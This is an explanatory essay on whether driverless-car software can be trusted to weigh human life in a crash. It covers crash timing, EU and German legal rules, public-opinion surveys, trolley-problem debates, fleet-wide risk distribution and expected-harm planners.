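# Can driverless car software be trusted to weigh human life in a crash? The evidence and its limits before release

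## What the software is asked to judge

In a driverless car, a computer system steers, accelerates and brakes with no human driver. Engineers call this an automated driving system (ADS), the hardware and software that together perform the whole driving task within stated conditions. Waymo, a subsidiary of Alphabet, runs a taxi service with such cars in American cities. It reports more than 200 million miles driven by the software alone in *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026).

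Sooner or later, a driverless car will meet a person in its path and have too little road left to stop. Braking in a straight line and swerving put different people at different risk, and the software selects a manoeuvre within about a second. Before releasing the car, a developer has to show that the software will make an acceptable choice. How to show this depends on what the software computes, in what order, and how much time it has.

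### Levels of automation and the operational design domain

SAE International, an engineering association, sorts driving automation into six levels in its *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). Level 0 means no driving automation. At Level 1 the system controls either steering or speed. At Level 2 it controls both, while a human driver watches the road. From Level 3 up, an automated driving system (ADS) performs the entire driving task while it is on. A Level 3 system may still need a human to take over. A Level 4 system must handle its own failures and stop safely without human help, but it drives only in certain areas or conditions. Level 5 would have no such limits. Waymo classes its taxis as Level 4.

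Those areas and conditions make up the operational design domain: the places, roads, weather and hours for which the developer designed the ADS. The European Commission, in its *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) on the approval of fully automated vehicles, lists rain, snow, fog, light, time of day, type of road and geographical area among the conditions that an ADS must recognise, and leaves it to the manufacturer to set the boundaries. Evidence of safety reaches as far as the domain in which someone gathered it. A good record on wide, dry suburban roads is weak evidence about a narrow street in snow. (The Commission amended these rules in March 2026 with *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026). The recitals, which Europalov reproduces, call for changes to several definitions, so the exact wording of 2022 may no longer apply.)

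Driver-assistance systems with a supervising human are a different case. At Level 2 the driver must monitor the road and, in the words of the Alliance for Automotive Innovation's *Levels of Automation*, "be prepared to take control at any time". Suppose such a car passes a school every morning for a year and hits nobody. The driver may have prevented a collision on two of those mornings by braking. Because the record reflects both the driver and the software, nobody can tell from it what the software would have done alone. Waymo calls the gradual improvement of driver assistance into full autonomy "a false summit". It competes with companies that take this route, so it has an interest in saying so, but the problem with the shared record does not depend on Waymo's view.

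### One emergency, step by step

A car driving down a city street at 50 km/h passes a row of parked vehicles with one metre to spare, and a pedestrian steps out from between them. *On Assumptions with Respect to Occlusions in Urban Environments* (Graubohm, Salem and colleagues, 2023) works through the geometry and timing of this situation, and *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (Waymo, 2025) outlines a working system. Together they give a fair picture of what has to happen.

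The car must first sense what is around it. Waymo's cars use cameras to pick up colour and signs, lidar to measure distance with laser pulses, and radar, which works through rain and fog, to measure speed. None of these helps while a tall parked vehicle stands between the car and a pedestrian. A sensor at the car's front corner gets a view round the obstacle sooner than one behind the windscreen, which matters when the encounter lasts only a second or two.

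The software next combines the sensor inputs to detect each new object and classify it as a pedestrian, a cyclist, a vehicle or something else. It works out the object's position and velocity from several consecutive readings, then predicts where each road user will be over the next few seconds. A pedestrian might keep walking, stop suddenly or jump back, and each possibility calls for a different response.

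The planner then compares possible paths for the car, such as braking in lane or braking and moving left, and picks one. In Waymo's design, a neural network generates the path, and a separate layer of onboard software checks it against physical limits and traffic law before the car follows it. Finally, the brakes build pressure, the wheels turn and the tyres grip as well as the road surface allows.

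Graubohm and colleagues put the time for classifying and tracking a new road user at 0.4 seconds or less. They allow one second for everything up to the response of the brakes, and they assume braking at 6.5 m/s², near the low end of what ordinary cars achieve. They took these figures from the literature or chose them as plausible; a good system may well beat one second. For a speed *v*, a reaction time *t* and a deceleration *a*, the distance to a standstill is

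*v t* + *v*² / (2*a*).

At 50 km/h the car travels 14 metres in the second before the brakes act, then needs another 15 to stop. The pedestrian, walking at 1.6 m/s, covers the metre between the parked vehicles and the car's path in about 0.6 seconds, so she is in front of the car before it begins to slow.

The short time also limits which kinds of computation the software can use. Waymo uses a vision-language model, related to the models behind chatbots, to interpret unusual scenes such as a burning vehicle on the road ahead. Waymo describes such models as too slow for real-time control, so a faster network handles emergencies. *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* reports that Waymo's co-chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov, told the newsletter Understanding AI that "milliseconds really matter" when an object appears from behind a parked car. In that interval,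 the software compares numbers attached to paths, using a method the developer chose long before, and does nothing that resembles moral deliberation.

### Three claims in one

Anyone who asserts that a car "assesses human life correctly" is making three claims at once, and each needs its own evidence.

One thing the software has to judge is whether a person is there. It has to detect an object, locate it accurately and label it as human, all early enough for the car to respond. Whether it does this is a question of fact, and testers can settle much of it by putting people or dummies in front of the sensors and comparing the output with what was there.

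Another claim is that the system estimates the harm of each manoeuvre well. The usual measure is expected harm, the probability of hitting a person multiplied by the severity of the injury that would follow. This claim is also factual, but it is much harder to check because the car carries out only one manoeuvre, and nobody observes the injuries that the others would have caused. The estimate also depends on every earlier step, including the prediction of where the pedestrian will go and a guess at how well the tyres will grip.

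The remaining claim is that the system ranks the manoeuvres acceptably. Even with perfect estimates, somebody has to set a standard for deciding whether a small risk to three passengers is preferable to a larger one to a single pedestrian. The law now sets part of that standard. EU rules, for example, forbid any weighting by personal characteristics.

The claims can fail separately. A system may detect a child at once but wrongly predict that she will wait at the kerb, so it registers her correctly but misjudges the harm. A system may also get the right result for a bad reason, such as stopping for a crouching child that it has labelled as a rubbish bin. An onlooker would think the car had behaved well, and the error would show only when the car had to choose between hitting the "bin" and swerving into a parked lorry.

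How the developer built the system partly determines whether an outsider can examine the claims one by one. Older designs linked separate modules through hand-written interfaces. Newer ones rely on large neural networks trained end to end, which means developers use errors in the final driving output to adjust every part of the network. Understanding AI describes Waymo's system as trained end to end but still divided into parts, one of which produces a list of objects that engineers can compare with the real scene. Tesla and Wayve, a British developer, stress the simplicity of a single network. Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, granted that the modular approach was easier to debug but said Tesla left it because "codifying human values was really difficult".

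A fully learned system may rank manoeuvres without any line of code or internal number that sets how much risk to a pedestrian offsets how much risk to a passenger. Claims about how it estimates harm and ranks manoeuvres are then claims about how the car behaves across many situations. Companies' systems may differ less than their marketing implies, as Understanding AI also argues. Wayve's own diagram includes a "safety expert sub-system" whose workings the company has not explained.

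### Most of the risk is settled earlier

At 50 km/h and with a one-metre gap, the pedestrian's fate depends mostly on decisions that the planner took before she appeared. If she steps out when the car is very close, its front passes before she reaches its path (though she may still walk into its side). If she steps out when the car is far away, it stops. In between, it can do neither. On the assumptions that Graubohm and colleagues make, and leaving aside a small correction for the width of her body, simple arithmetic gives the limits of that stretch:

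| Speed | Gap to parked vehicles | Car passes first if nearer than | Car stops in time if farther than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 km/h | 1 m | 8.7 m | 28.7 m |
| 50 km/h | 2 m | 17.4 m | 28.7 m |
| 30 km/h | 1 m | 5.2 m | 13.7 m |
| 30 km/h | 2 m | 10.4 m | 13.7 m |

Slowing the car and widening the gap cuts the dangerous stretch from 20 metres to little more than 3. No plausible improvement in emergency braking would do as much. Engineering studies recommend similar behaviour. In a scenario from *Towards Efficient Hazard Identification in the Concept Phase of Driverless Vehicle Development* (2020), a pedestrian comes out from a hidden spot and stops at the centre line, and the automated car slows down, moves as far to the side as its lane allows and creeps past.

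Caution also makes trips slower, however. Graubohm and colleagues simulated a car passing three parked motorhomes with about 30 centimetres to spare, on a street with a limit of 30 km/h. A car that ignored the spaces hidden by the motorhomes took 16.8 seconds. A car that always kept to a speed from which it could stop for a walking pedestrian took 29.1 seconds and fell below walking pace beside each motorhome. With the most pessimistic assumptions, which included black ice and sprinting pedestrians, the trip took 76 seconds. Nobody would accept city traffic at that pace, so every developer picks a speed that leaves some chance of hitting someone. In doing so, the developer already ranks manoeuvres, weighing a small probability of grave injury to a pedestrian against a few seconds for everyone on the road. A fleet repeats that trade-off thousands of times a day. Graubohm and colleagues conclude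 that developers should not settle such trade-offs alone. Existing rules help little, because the Commission demands "risk minimising behaviour" near hidden pedestrians but does not specify a speed.

According to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a preliminary account by the US accident investigators, a Waymo car travelling at 17 mph struck a nine-year-old in Santa Monica, California, on 23 January 2026. She had crossed quickly between two stopped cars near her school, and she reported minor injuries. The speed limit was 25 mph at that spot but 15 mph some 40 feet earlier. A Waymo employee in Michigan phoned the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb, but no one at that distance can intervene in the second before an impact. Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) states that the system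 detected the child as soon as she began to emerge and braked to under 6 mph before contact. The federal road-safety regulator, NHTSA, opened an investigation to find out whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" so close to a school at drop-off time, according to its *ODI Resume* (2026). Even if Waymo's account of the braking is accurate, the car may not have been cautious enough.

On these accounts, the Santa Monica crash did not involve a choice between victims. It would have come closer if a cyclist had been riding beside the car, so that swerving endangered the cyclist and braking alone still meant hitting the child. In a dilemma crash of that kind, every manoeuvre still open puts someone at risk, and the choice decides who. The trolley problem, a philosophical thought experiment about a runaway tram that will kill one group of people or another, follows the same pattern.

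Researchers disagree about how much attention dilemma crashes deserve. In *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios*, Suryana, Calvert and colleagues (2025) side with the critics who consider them too unlikely to guide design, and point instead to crosswalks with poor visibility and left turns across traffic. They asked 18 specialists about a car that comes up behind a slow cyclist. A double yellow line forbids overtaking, and the passenger will reach an important meeting on time only if the car keeps its speed. The specialists consistently put safety first and showed some flexibility about the traffic rule. Such interviews show how experts reason, but they cannot establish how often dilemma crashes occur. Even a very rare case needs an answer in advance, because the same software drives every car in the fleet. The critics do establish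 that a developer who proved good behaviour only in dilemma crashes would have left most of the risk unexamined.

### Verification and validation

To show that a system is safe, engineers use verification, which checks that it meets its specification, and validation, which checks that the specified system is safe in real use. Suppose the specification requires the car to stop for any pedestrian who emerges at 1.6 m/s. Engineers can verify this on a test track with a dummy on a rail. But Graubohm and colleagues point out that young children can run at about 10 km/h. At that speed, a child crosses a one-metre gap in less than 0.4 seconds, so a car could pass every verification test and still be unsafe outside a school.

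Validation therefore requires deciding how much risk is acceptable. In the 2022 text, the European Commission calls a risk unreasonable if it exceeds that of a manually driven vehicle in comparable service, and requires the manufacturer to set acceptance criteria, which determine the validation targets. Engineers can write a precise specification for detecting people and test the software against it. It is less clear what rule the software should use to rank manoeuvres, and proving that it follows a given rule does not show that the rule is right.

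Developers offer many kinds of evidence before release, from mathematical proofs to millions of test miles. It matters which of three claims each supports: that the system registers the person, that it estimates the harm of each manoeuvre well, or that it ranks the manoeuvres acceptably. A strong result of one kind is easily mistaken for support for all three.

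## What counts as an acceptable weighing of harm

A test can show that a planner ranks manoeuvres acceptably only after someone has defined "acceptably". European Union law partly defines it. For the rest, people have turned to public opinion, moral philosophy, the pattern of injuries across a whole fleet, and the ordinary duty of care that road users owe one another. These standards sometimes conflict, and some are too vague to test against.

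### The European clauses

Annex II of the European Commission's 2022 regulation sets the performance requirements for fully automated vehicles. The automated driving system (ADS) must give the highest priority to protecting human life. Point 2.1.1.1 covers dilemma crashes, where there is "an unavoidable alternative risk to human life", and says the ADS must not provide for "any weighting on the basis of personal characteristics of humans". Point 2.1.1.2 forbids subordinating the protection of people outside the vehicle to that of people inside it. Under point 2.1.2, the strategy for avoiding or softening a collision should take into account how vulnerable the road users are. The first two points use "shall", but the point on vulnerability uses only "should", so a manufacturer that ignored vulnerability would have to explain why but would not clearly be in breach.

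A formula makes it easier to see what these clauses touch. Suppose the planner scores each manoeuvre by adding up, over everyone nearby,

*w* × *p* × *s*,

where *p* (the probability of a collision) times *s* (the severity of the injury) is the expected harm to that person, and *w* is a weight for how much the person's injury counts. Point 2.1.1.1 rules out choosing *w* by sex, age or social position. Point 2.1.1.2 rules out a smaller *w* for a pedestrian than for a passenger. A planner may contain no such formula, but testers can still ask whether it behaves as if it did.

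The ban on subordination applies in only one direction, and nothing in Annex II stops a manufacturer from giving a passenger less weight than a pedestrian. Even equal weights tend to move risk towards the passengers, because the car's body protects them. At 30 km/h, a belted passenger will usually escape serious injury in a collision with a parked van, while a pedestrian struck at that speed may not. With *w* set to 1 for both, hitting the van therefore gives the lower total harm.

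Annex II also doesn't specify whether the number of people at risk should matter. The ADS has to "minimise risks to safety of the vehicle occupants and other road users", which a manufacturer could read as a requirement to minimise total risk, so that two people outweigh one. But the text doesn't mention a total, and a lawyer could equally argue that each person has a separate claim to protection.

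When the European Commission amended the regulation in March 2026, it did not change these clauses or the 2022 definition of unreasonable risk. It rewrote the definitions of "ADS feature", "operational function" and "tactical function", adjusted the rules on assessment and added an annex on automated valet parking. The new annex sets a plainer rule than Annex II. It caps the speed at 30 km/h and requires the car to avoid all collisions with road users or obstacles in its direction of travel. The Commission evidently expects the car to be able to stop at that speed in a car park, so the question of whom to hit should not arise.

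In June 2026 a UN forum on vehicle standards approved the first global regulations for automated driving systems, which were expected to take effect in about a month (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). A United Nations notice of 30 July (2026) gives a slower timetable for draft UN Regulation No. 185, the version that governs vehicle approvals. Member countries have six months to object, and the regulation takes effect unless more than a fifth of them do, so it cannot be in force before the end of January 2027.

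Regulation No. 185 may not have an equivalent of the European clauses. UN News lists audited safety management, credible test environments, in-service monitoring, data recording and performance at least equal to that of a competent human driver. It does not mention weighing lives, though a short news summary could easily omit such a clause. The session reports collected in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) describe drafts that rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, safety case and monitoring than on strict tests with pass marks. Such rules can require a manufacturer to justify how it weighs harm without prescribing a method.

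### The German rules

The European wording closely resembles earlier German texts. In 2016 the German transport minister appointed an Ethics Commission on automated driving, which included lawyers and philosophers and was chaired by Udo Di Fabio, a former constitutional judge. It published its rules in 2017. Rule 7 puts human life above animals and property. In Rule 8, the commission warned that a choice between one human life and another depends on the actual situation, and that nobody can program it in a way that is beyond ethical dispute. Rule 9 strictly prohibits any distinction by age, gender, or physical or mental constitution when an accident is unavoidable.

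Parliament wrote much of this into section 1e of the Road Traffic Act in 2021. A vehicle with an autonomous driving function must have an accident-avoidance system that aims to avoid and reduce harm. Where some harm is unavoidable, the system must put human life above all other legal interests. Where the unavoidable harm is to human life, it must not weigh people further by personal characteristics. A decree of 2022 added the rule that the protection of people outside must not come second to that of the occupants. It goes by the name "Mercedes rule", because a Mercedes official had suggested in 2016 that the company's cars would save their occupants first. (The company soon distanced itself from the remark.)

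Neither the act nor the decree settles whether a car may hit one person to spare five. The Ethics Commission had tried to answer this and could not agree. Its Rule 9 forbids offsetting victims against one another, but allows that general programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable. The Federal Constitutional Court had held, in a ruling on hijacked airliners, that a state which sacrifices innocent people to save others treats them as mere instruments. The commission weighed that ruling against the fact that engineers write the software long before anyone knows who the victims will be.

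The argument for sparing the larger group has some force. Suppose six people will one day be in a car's way, five on one side and one on the other, and each is equally likely to occupy any of the six places. If the car always spares the larger group, each person's chance of dying is 1 in 6. If it always spares the single person, the chance is 5 in 6. Before knowing where they will stand, all six therefore have reason to prefer the car that spares the group.

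However, the whole argument depends on the assumption of equal chances. Someone who cycles to work alone will more often be the single person, and a parent with two small children will more often be in the group. Sparing the larger group then lowers the risk for some people by raising it for others. The Ethics Commission made its argument conditional on risk falling equally for every road user, which is unlikely in real traffic.

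The German ethics commission on automated driving refused to conclude that a car may sacrifice one person to save several. It did think that reducing the number of deaths might be permissible when several people are already in immediate danger, for instance if a car is about to kill three people and can still steer to hit only one of them. It also held that people who take part in creating traffic risks must not sacrifice those who don't. Opinion is also divided outside Germany. The Austrian lawyer Iris Eisenberger argues that the right to life in the European Convention on Human Rights forbids an algorithm that picks the smallest number of deaths. Other lawyers see no such prohibition, and point out that the same right obliges states to protect life.

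Criminal law offers limited help here. In 1915 the jurist Josef Kohler described a driver who can no longer stop but can still steer, with people ahead, to the left and to the right. Kohler asked whether a court should punish the driver for turning the wheel and so killing one person instead of another, and he answered "certainly not". He was judging, after the event, one person who had no time to think, whereas a developer decides in advance, with plenty of time, for every car in a fleet. An excuse for Kohler's driver therefore does not justify a program that does the same thing, and the Ethics Commission warned against treating it as a justification.

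### Age and injury

Older people die of injuries that younger people survive. In *Impact Speed and a Pedestrian's Risk of Severe Injury or Death* (2011), a study for the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, Brian Tefft estimated from American crash records that a 70-year-old struck at 25 mph has about the same average risk of severe injury or death as a 30-year-old struck at 35 mph. To estimate *s* accurately, a planner therefore needs to know at least roughly how old the person is, even though age is a personal characteristic.

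An invented case shows how much can depend on this. A car can steer left, with a 30 per cent chance of hitting a 70-year-old, or right, with a 40 per cent chance of hitting a 30-year-old. If hit at this speed, the 70-year-old would have a 30 per cent chance of dying, the 30-year-old 10 per cent, and an adult of unknown age 20 per cent.

| What the planner counts | Left (70-year-old) | Right (30-year-old) | The car steers |
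|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of death, ignoring age | 0.30 × 0.20 = 0.06 | 0.40 × 0.20 = 0.08 | left |
| Risk of death, using age to estimate injury | 0.30 × 0.30 = 0.09 | 0.40 × 0.10 = 0.04 | right |
| Years of life lost, with 15 and 50 years remaining | 0.09 × 15 = 1.35 | 0.04 × 50 = 2.00 | left |

Counting years of life plainly breaks the ban, since it makes *w* depend on age. Using age to estimate injury is harder to judge. A manufacturer could defend it by saying that both people count equally and that age enters only as a medical fact. If the software ignored that fact, more people would die, most of them old. But the 30-year-old could reply that the car steered at him only because he was young.

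The text favours the 30-year-old. Point 2.1.1.1 is mandatory, bans "any" weighting, and deals specifically with crashes in which somebody must bear the risk. Point 2.1.2 is a recommendation about avoiding and softening collisions in general. One way to reconcile them is to read "vulnerability" as depending on how someone is travelling. A cyclist is vulnerable because no car body surrounds her, and she is a cyclist only while riding. On this reading, the planner is allowed to expect worse injuries for anyone on foot or on a bicycle, but must treat all pedestrians alike.

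Even that distinction is sometimes hard to apply. Annex II lists wheelchair users among the road users that an ADS must detect, alongside cyclists and people on scooters. A wheelchair is a means of transport, but it usually also reveals something about the user's "physical constitution", which Rule 9 of the Ethics Commission forbids as a basis for distinguishing between people. The software is right to give a wheelchair extra room before a crash is imminent, so it would be odd if it had to ignore the wheelchair in the last second.

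Children raise a different problem, because age also affects *p*. A six-year-old at the kerb is more likely than an adult to run into the road, and a planner that could not distinguish them would drive too fast past a school. The ban still lets the car slow down for children, since it applies only once a risk to someone's life is unavoidable. A defensible policy would therefore use age freely when extra caution delays the car by only a few seconds, and disregard it when the only choice left is who gets hurt. Whoever inspects the decision rule would have to check that the software keeps these two uses of age separate, which may be difficult in a network trained end to end.

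### What people say they want

Where no law settles the question, a developer might ask the public. Jean-François Bonnefon, Azim Shariff and Iyad Rahwan ran six online surveys with 1,928 participants in the United States for *The Social Dilemma of Autonomous Vehicles* (2016). In one, 182 people considered a car that could either kill ten pedestrians or swerve and kill its passenger, and 76 per cent thought it more moral to sacrifice the passenger. Approval fell to about 23 per cent when the sacrifice would save only one pedestrian.

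In the final survey by Bonnefon and colleagues, participants rated how likely they would be to buy a driverless car on a scale from 0 to 100. The median answer was 59 for a car without government rules on whom to sacrifice, and 21 if the government required it to save the greater number. Bonnefon and colleagues warned that if driverless cars turn out to be much safer than human drivers, a rule that puts buyers off could cause more deaths than it prevents.

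Edmond Awad and colleagues (2018) put the question to far more people in *The Moral Machine Experiment*. In each session, visitors to a website judged thirteen scenarios, choosing which of two groups a driverless car with failed brakes would kill. The scenarios varied the characters' species (human or pet), number, age, sex, fitness and social status, whether they were passengers or pedestrians, whether they were crossing legally, and whether the car had to swerve to spare them. This variation meant the researchers could estimate the influence of each feature separately. The site collected almost 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories.

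The strongest preferences were for sparing humans over animals, larger groups over smaller ones, and the young over the old. Respondents were 49 percentage points more likely to spare a young character than an old one. They also tended to spare people of higher social status, such as an executive over a homeless person. The preference for the young was weaker in a group of mostly Asian countries that included Japan, but respondents as a whole still favoured the kind of distinction that Rule 9 and the European clauses forbid.

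In *Life and Death Decisions of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray argued that the method had produced much of this result. Visitors to the Moral Machine had to choose one group or the other, so someone who believed that age should not matter could not say so, and small leanings could add up to an apparent demand for discrimination. When Bigman and Gray added the option of treating both sides equally in their own studies, people overwhelmingly wanted driverless cars to ignore gender, age and status.

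Bigman and Gray's result fits the law much better, but engineers cannot work out from it what to build. In a dilemma crash, a car that treats two people equally still has to take some path. It could choose at random, stay in its lane or take the path with the lower chance of a collision, and all of these ignore age. A defender of the forced choice could add that "treat them equally" appeals to survey respondents because it lets them avoid the question. Both studies probably measured real attitudes. People dislike the idea of a car that ranks human beings, but many will rank them when they have no other option.

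Surveys cannot settle what is right, partly because the answers change with the wording. They also changed when Bonnefon and colleagues asked people about buying a car instead of judging one. Visitors to the Moral Machine chose to take part, and many were young, educated men. The deeper problem is that a majority can want something unjust, which better sampling would not fix. If nine out of ten people in a perfectly representative survey wanted cars to spare executives before homeless people, homeless people's complaint would be no weaker.

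Surveys can still show that a policy is likely to meet with outrage or refusal, which a regulator should know even if it goes ahead. Awad and colleagues argued that ethical principles for driverless cars would be of little use if they led citizens to reject the cars. The findings on the number of lives saved deserve particular attention because most people in both large surveys wanted the car to save more lives rather than fewer, and neither German nor European law specifies whether it may.

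### The dispute over trolley cases

All of these surveys are modelled on the trolley problem, which many philosophers consider a mistake. Philippa Foot introduced the runaway tram in a 1967 article on abortion. In her example, the driver can steer from a track with five workers to a track with one. Judith Jarvis Thomson later replaced the driver with a bystander at the switch, and compared the case with pushing a fat man off a bridge to stop the tram. Most people think that the bystander may divert the tram but that nobody may push the man, although both acts kill one person to save five. Thomson wanted to explain this difference. Both she and Foot took the verdicts for granted and did not use the cases to find out what to do. If anything, the cases show that counting lives is not enough to decide whether an act is acceptable.

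Sven Nyholm and Jilles Smids (2016), in *The Ethics of Accident-Algorithms for Self-Driving Cars*, describe three ways in which programming a car for crashes differs from the trolley problem. The person at the switch decides alone and in a moment, whereas engineers, companies and regulators can take years over the software and consult whomever they like. Trolley cases also leave out moral and legal responsibility, so it makes no difference whether the five workers ignored a warning sign, but in real traffic it matters who caused the danger. Finally, the outcomes in trolley cases are certain, while a car's planner has only probabilities to work with.

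The last of these differences changes the problem more than it may seem to. Suppose one path carries a 10 per cent chance of killing two people together, and the other a 30 per cent chance of killing one person. The first path has fewer expected deaths, 0.2 against 0.3, and exposes nobody to more than a 10 per cent risk. If the 30 per cent chance were 15 per cent instead, the second path would have fewer expected deaths, 0.15 against 0.2, but the person on it would still face a higher risk than anyone on the first. Being sure that one certain death is better than two does not settle this choice.

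Noah Goodall (2016), in *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management*, proposed treating the weighing of harm as risk management. Every lane position and following distance puts someone at a little risk, and the developer can estimate that risk and decide how much to accept. Johannes Himmelreich (2018), in *Never Mind the Trolley*, drew attention to everyday conflicts between safety and traffic flow, such as those at a crosswalk with a poor view.

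Geoff Keeling (2020) replied to such objections in *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles*. (Suryana and colleagues list the paper among the critics of trolley cases, but Keeling defends the use of such cases.) Some critics object that such crashes hardly ever happen. Keeling answered that a thought experiment need not be a forecast, because its purpose is to hold everything else constant and test whether one feature matters morally. He argued that the uncertainty and responsibility in real crashes show only that verdicts on trolley cases should not be applied directly to cars. In his view, a principle for risky choices must still give sensible answers as the risks approach certainty, and simple cases are a good place to check this. Others object that a neural network does not deliberate about moral principles. Keeling replied that its developers do, because they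 decide what the training rewards.

Keeling seems right that trolley cases can expose a bad principle. For example, the rule "always protect the passenger" looks indefensible if following it means hitting a school class. But his critics seem right that such cases cannot establish how much weight to give a cyclist's one-in-a-million risk. A developer who passed a hundred of them would have shown very little about driving in ordinary traffic.

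### Small choices across a fleet

In *The Trolley, the Bull Bar, and Why Engineers Should Care...* (2019), Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan imagine a driverless car between a lorry and a cyclist. If the car keeps a little closer to the cyclist, its passengers are slightly safer and the cyclist is slightly less safe. No single journey contains a dilemma, but over millions of journeys the position in the lane affects how many cyclists and how many passengers die. They call this the statistical trolley problem.

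Suppose, using invented figures, that a car in the middle of its lane has a 3 in 100 million chance of killing the cyclist as it passes and a 1 in 100 million chance of killing a passenger. Moving 20 centimetres towards the lorry changes those chances to 2 and 1.5 in 100 million. If a fleet makes a billion such passes, 30 cyclists and 10 passengers would die with the car in the middle position, compared with 20 cyclists and 15 passengers with it nearer the lorry. The move saves five lives overall, but five more passengers die. An engineer who chose that position for comfort, without considering ethics, would make the same trade.

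Bull bars, the rigid bars on the front of some large cars, protect the car and its occupants but make a collision worse for a pedestrian. The European Union restricted them because they shifted risk from one group to another, even though nobody could identify a particular victim in advance. Regulators could follow this precedent and judge driving software by how it shifts risk between groups.

Existing European law only partly protects people outside the vehicle from being put at greater risk. The European Commission defines unreasonable risk by the "overall level of risk for the vehicle occupants and other road users". Suppose human drivers in a comparable service cause 100 deaths, 60 inside their vehicles and 40 outside. Over the same distance, a driverless fleet causes 20 deaths inside and 50 outside. The total falls from 100 to 70, so the fleet passes if "overall" means the sum, even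 though it kills a quarter more people outside its vehicles than the human drivers did. Point 2.1.1.2 might rule this out, since the fleet seems to have put occupants' safety ahead of other people's. But that clause appears among the requirements for emergencies, and the extra deaths could come from ordinary driving, such as passing people slightly too close and too fast.

A standard for distributing risk would have to define a fair distribution. At a minimum, it could require that no group of road users be worse off than with human drivers. A stricter standard would require that the groups at greatest risk gain the most. A European Commission expert group leaned towards the stricter view in *Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2020). It recommended that cars behave differently around pedestrians and cyclists where this is necessary to give them the same protection as others. It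 also recommended that developers handle crash dilemmas through the distribution of risk and shared ethical principles. Suryana and colleagues object that the advice on dilemmas assumes an unavoidable crash and so does not fully address routine driving. This objection applies less to the statistical argument, which covers routine choices such as lane position next to a cyclist.

The greater difficulty is measuring the harm to passengers and pedestrians. Researchers can count passenger deaths per kilometre travelled, but pedestrians do not travel in the car, and how often it comes close to them depends on where the company chooses to operate. A fleet that moves from the suburbs to a city centre may injure more pedestrians without driving any worse. Any comparison between the two groups therefore needs a baseline of human drivers on the same streets. A test before release also has to rely on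 estimates, because the deaths have not happened yet.

### A duty of care

In *Exceptional Driving Principles for Autonomous Vehicles* (2022), J. Christian Gerdes, an engineer at Stanford University, and colleagues base their standard on the law that already governs human drivers. They argue that all road users owe one another a duty of care, much of which is spelled out in traffic rules, and that a driverless car should meet this duty towards everyone. If somebody else breaches theirs and creates a conflict, the car should do what it can to avoid a collision, and may break a traffic rule if necessary, for example by crossing a double yellow line into an empty lane. But it may not avoid the collision by breaching its duty to a third person.

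If a cyclist rides through a red light in front of the car while a pedestrian waits on the pavement, the car should brake as hard as it can and may swerve into an empty lane. It must not mount the pavement, even if this would save the cyclist and only injure the pedestrian. No one has to compare the two people's lives, guess their ages or estimate how badly each would be hurt. The German Ethics Commission reached much the same conclusion when it held that those who create the risks of traffic must not sacrifice people who are not involved.

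As a standard for testing, the duty of care has clear advantages over a ranking of lives. An assessor can write down a scenario, establish who had the right of way and check whether the car endangered someone who had done nothing wrong. Courts have judged drivers in similar terms for a century. The duty also explains why dilemma crashes seem hopeless in the abstract, since it depends on how everybody came to be there and a trolley case usually leaves that out.

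The principle has some uncomfortable consequences. If five teenagers run into the road and one man stands on the pavement, the car must brake and hit the teenagers rather than swerve into the man. Most survey respondents would probably object, since they wanted the larger number to live. A child who runs after a ball has also broken a traffic rule, but Gerdes and colleagues do not say that she has forfeited any protection, which would be cruel. The car must still make every effort to avoid her that does not endanger someone else, and the law has long expected drivers to allow for children who behave like children. The principle does not help when both people at risk are blameless, as when a tyre bursts and the car has to slide towards one of two pedestrians on opposite pavements. The developer then has to rely on expected harm and the ban on personal characteristics.

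The competent human driver in the new UN rules resembles this standard but covers less. Suryana and colleagues describe the reference drivers in earlier UN guidelines as ethically straightforward, because they deal with situations such as a car cutting in, where everyone gains if the ADS reacts well. There is probably no comparable skill in choosing between two victims. People act by reflex in the last second before a crash, and driving tests do not assess such choices.

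Human drivers show their competence in the seconds and minutes before a crash. A driver who hits a child outside a school at drop-off time may have met her duty if she was driving at walking pace, but may have failed in it if she was driving at the speed limit, however quickly she braked. A rule for choosing between victims would not help decide whether the Waymo car in Santa Monica was going too fast.

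## Inspecting and proving the decision rule

If a planner weighs harm by a written rule, an assessor can read the rule before the car is released, and a mathematician may be able to prove that the software always follows it. Neither check requires crashes or test miles. Researchers have built planners with written rules, in which anyone can look up how much a pedestrian's injury counts. In the cars that companies now run in traffic, however, the weighing may exist only as millions of numbers inside a neural network, with no written rule to inspect.

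### From impact speed to expected harm

A planner with an explicit rule scores each candidate path with the sum introduced earlier, *w* × *p* × *s* (weight, collision probability and injury severity) over everyone nearby. It usually adds penalties for delay and discomfort, then chooses the path with the lowest total.

Engineers often define *s* as the probability of a serious injury and read it off a logistic curve. This is an S-shaped curve that rises slowly at low impact speeds, steeply in the middle, and slowly again as injury becomes almost certain. Brian Tefft's study of American pedestrians put the average risk of severe injury at 10 per cent for an impact at 16 mph (26 km/h), 50 per cent at 31 mph (50 km/h) and 90 per cent at 46 mph (74 km/h). With the speed *v* in km/h, the curve

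*s* = 1 / (1 + e^(−0.091 × (*v* − 50)))

passes very close to all three points. It shows why even late braking is worth a lot. A car that slows from 50 to 40 km/h before it hits someone cuts the risk of severe injury from 50 to about 29 per cent.

Tefft's risk curve is based on crashes from the 1990s, when fewer Americans drove tall SUVs and pickups. It also averages over people of every age and build, so a planner that uses it assigns each person the group's average risk. The European ban on weighting by personal characteristics gives designers a reason to keep using that average.

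### A planner with its principles on view

Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, built a complete planner around expected harm. At each time step, it generates many possible paths and calculates the risk each one poses to every road user. It then groups the paths into classes by whether they meet certain requirements and scores those in the best available class. The car follows the best-scoring path for a moment before the planner starts again.

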